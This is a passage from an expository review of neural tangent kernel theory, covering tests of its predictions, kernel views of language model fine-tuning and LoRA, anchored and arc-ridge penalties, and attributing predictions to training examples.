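*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) proved that this failure depends on the order of limits. If depth grows slowly enough with the size of the dataset, and training stops at a suitable time, the infinitely wide network still gives sensible predictions. The result applies when the inputs lie on a sphere and the width is much larger than the depth.

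Stronger conclusions about training need the kernel to stay nearly constant. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested three of them. One concerns natural gradient descent, which divides each step by the kernel so that all error modes shrink at the same rate. An earlier theorem guarantees fast convergence if the network's derivatives change by no more than one sixth of the square root of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue anywhere in the region the weights might cross. A two-layer ReLU network with 16 training examples failed this condition even at a width of ten million, and a WideResNet on 400 images exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so these networks might still converge quickly, but the theorem couldn't explain why.

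The second test used bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and learns its reward. The algorithm adds a bonus to actions whose rewards are uncertain, using the empirical NTK to compute the uncertainty. The constants from the infinite-width proof make the bonus so large that the algorithm explores almost all the time, and it often did no better than choosing at random. When Wenger and colleagues adjusted the scale of the uncertainty to the data instead, the kernel-based bonus gave results close to the best they found.

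The third test concerned forgetting, the loss of accuracy on old tasks when a network learns new ones. Kernel theory suggests that wider networks forget less because their weights move less. This was true of two-layer networks on rotated digits. WideResNets forgot less with width only when training was too short for them to learn each task well. When they trained fully, their weights moved a long way at every width, and greater width did not reduce forgetting.

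Kernel theory has been more successful with learning rates. In linear networks, the growth of the top eigenvalue helps explain why tuned rates transfer between widths under μP. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, the paper by Lauditi and colleagues that reports this result, also found that in nonlinear networks, the way training changes the singular values of the weight matrices depends on the task. In residual networks on CIFAR-10, training pushed a few singular values away from the rest, in nearly the same way at widths 256 and 2,048. With many outputs, as in ImageNet or language modelling, training changed the whole distribution, so a theory that tracks only a few singular values is not enough.

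### Fine-tuning close to the pretrained weights

A fixed kernel has the best chance of describing a large modern network during fine-tuning. The kernel is the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights, so it already contains the features the network learned in pretraining. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) worked out when this kernel should stay fixed.

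Their explanation depends on the prompt. To classify a film review, one can add "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" as the missing word. Fine-tuning then resembles the pretraining task, and a good model starts with small errors. If these errors go to zero as the pretrained model gets wider, the weights barely need to move and the kernel stays fixed, consistent with Chizat and colleagues' criterion for lazy training. The argument doesn't apply to a new output layer with random weights, because it starts with large errors.

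People usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which needs a different kernel. Early in training, Adam moves each weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient, so the kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)).

For gradients of (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 3), the ordinary NTK is 0.6 but this kernel is 3.1, because the small gradient entries count as much as the large ones. The formula holds only early in training. Malladi and colleagues cite a proof by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

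In experiments on 14 language tasks, the kernel performed well only with a meaningful prompt. When it did, a fixed kernel could often also describe how fine-tuning proceeded.

The kernel view also helps explain LoRA, a popular method that freezes a weight matrix W and trains a low-rank addition BA. B usually starts at zero and A at random. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the gradient for B is GAᵀ, and the gradient for A is initially zero. The kernel therefore consists of inner products between random projections of the full gradients. Random projections approximately preserve inner products, so LoRA starts with nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, up to a constant factor.

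More recent work makes the kernel description hold by design. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add an anchored penalty that pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values. They bound the distance the weights can move by a constant times

(1 − exp(−ρt))/ρ.

Without the penalty, this factor would be t. At t = 1,000, a penalty of ρ = 0.01 reduces it from 1,000 to 100, and it never exceeds 100, however long training continues.

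Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' bound on the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models is weaker. It keeps growing with training time and is above zero even for an exactly linear model. A very strong penalty also hurt performance in their experiments. More usefully, where the linearization is accurate, the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues before fine-tuning correlates strongly with how well LoRA later performs. They suggest using this spread to choose which layers to train.

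Other papers now treat the approximation as a working assumption. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses it to design low-rank updates that match the outputs of full fine-tuning, and *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) supports its kernel analysis with a measurement on LLaMA-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. None of this gives a reason to expect the kernel to stay fixed when a model's initial outputs are far from those it has to learn.

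### Which penalty suits a network that learns features?

Weight decay can damage a pretrained network by shrinking weights that hold useful features. One alternative is an anchored penalty, which pulls weights toward their pretrained values instead of toward zero. Whittle and colleagues proved that even a vanishingly weak anchored penalty changes the solution that gradient descent reaches once the network learns features.

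Their smallest example has two weights and the output f(x) = θ₁θ₂x, with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1. Every point on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1 fits it exactly. Starting from (1, 0), gradient flow ends at about (1.27, 0.79). With a tiny penalty anchored at the starting weights, the weights first approach this point and then drift slowly along the curve to about (1.38, 0.72), the point on the curve closest to the start. With a little weight decay instead, they drift to (1, 1). Weakening either penalty slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends.

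The two endpoints differ from gradient flow's because gradient flow follows a curved path, while the anchored penalty measures straight-line distance. In the kernel regime the derivatives are constant, so this curvature is absent and the anchored penalty causes no drift. The drift is harmless in this example because every point on the curve gives the same function, but in a larger network, weights that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions on new inputs.

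Whittle and colleagues therefore propose geodesic ridge, a penalty on distance measured along the curved surface on which gradient flow moves. They prove that a vanishingly weak geodesic ridge penalty leaves the solution of gradient flow unchanged. Computing it takes too long for large networks, so they replace it with arc ridge, the squared length s² of the path that the weights have travelled. Its gradient always points back along that path, so it can't push the weights off it. Under gradient flow, training stops when the norm of the loss gradient falls to 2ρs, which makes arc ridge a form of early stopping.

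They tested the penalties on predicting age from photographs with a pretrained ResNet-18 and review scores from text with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Strong weight decay and strong anchored penalties greatly increased the test error, while strong arc ridge increased it only a little. With weak penalties and early stopping, all three did about equally well. The experiments show that arc ridge is safer when the coefficient is too high, but not that it produces a better network when the coefficient is well chosen.

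The argument also depends on the gradient flow solution being worth keeping. That is plausible for a pretrained network, whose weights already contain useful features. But a network that starts from random weights may do better if the penalty moves it away from that solution, as happens when weight decay causes grokking. Whittle and colleagues acknowledge this.

### Attributing a prediction to training examples

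If the initial output is zero, the kernel regression formula is a sum with one term αᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) per training example, where α = Θ⁻¹y. Even when the kernel is exactly right, an example's term can differ from the effect of including that example in the training set. Suppose two training examples both have label 1 and a kernel value of 0.5 with each other, and each has a value of 1 with itself. A new input has kernel values of 0.9 and 0.4 with them. Both coefficients αᵢ are 2/3, so the examples contribute 0.60 and 0.27, and the prediction is 0.87. Without the second example, the prediction would be 0.90, so including it lowers the prediction slightly even though its term is positive.

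When the kernel changes, the sum still exists, but each term becomes an integral over training. Under gradient flow without weight decay,

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) rᵢ(t) dt.

Lauditi and colleagues discuss this form, which Pedro Domingos called a path kernel in 2020. It is exact for infinitesimal steps but hard to use, because it requires knowing the kernel and the errors at every moment of training. For finite steps it is only approximate, and the terms it leaves out are important during a catapult and at the edge of stability.

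Weight decay makes the calculation simpler, because the ridge regression formula for a converged homogeneous network of degree k can be rewritten as

f(x) = (1/(kρ)) Σᵢ Θ∞(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

so the final kernel and the remaining training errors are enough. Each example contributes in proportion to the error that weight decay leaves on it. This is still not the effect of removing an example. With a fixed kernel, researchers can calculate that effect by deleting a row and a column from the kernel matrix. With a learned kernel, removing an example also changes the features that the network learns from the others, and only retraining the network would reveal how.

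### First approximation or wrong regime?

The best argument for the fixed kernel is that it gives definite predictions without a trained network. It has an explicit formula for common architectures, so researchers can study networks too wide to train, without random variation between runs. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the kernels of fully connected networks were more accurate than the networks themselves. St-Arnaud and colleagues argue for reasons like these that the NTK is a good baseline. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes it as a practical diagnostic tool, useful for transfer learning and the search for new architectures.

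St-Arnaud and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks in the kernel regime learn no features. If each of n hidden units changes by about 1/√n, the whole layer changes by a vector of length about 1, which doesn't vanish as the network widens. But the layer's activation vector has length about √n, so the relative change does vanish, and so does the change in the kernel, which is an average over units. Their observation corrects a loose description of the kernel regime but doesn't expand what a fixed kernel can learn.

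Their measurements don't fit the kernel regime well either. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text. When the width rose from 10,000 to 30,000, the largest change in any single unit rose from 0.096 to 0.138, although it would have fallen in the kernel regime. The norm of the whole layer's change more than doubled, from 4.9 to 10.6, when it should have stayed about the same. These networks probably moved away from their kernels as they widened, perhaps because the learning rate was not scaled to the width.

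The opposing view is that the theory describes idealized networks that nobody would choose to train. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) argued early on that the NTK is little more than a random-feature method, and that regularization, large learning rates and momentum all move the weights away from the region where it applies. The strongest evidence for this view comes from Vyas and colleagues, whose networks got closer to the kernel as they widened, as the theorem predicts, but performed worse. In such cases, the infinite-width limit leaves out what makes the finite network perform well.

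Much of the disagreement comes from comparing errors at one dataset size with how errors change as data grows. A kernel within a few points of a network on one dataset is a good baseline for that dataset, but the exponents that Vyas and colleagues report imply that the ratio of the kernel's error to the network's grows with dataset size. Researchers can check a particular network by training both it and its linearization on datasets of several sizes. If the two errors fall at the same proportional rate, the fixed kernel captures how that network benefits from more data. If the network's error falls faster, a close match on the smallest dataset is weak evidence of a close match on the largest.
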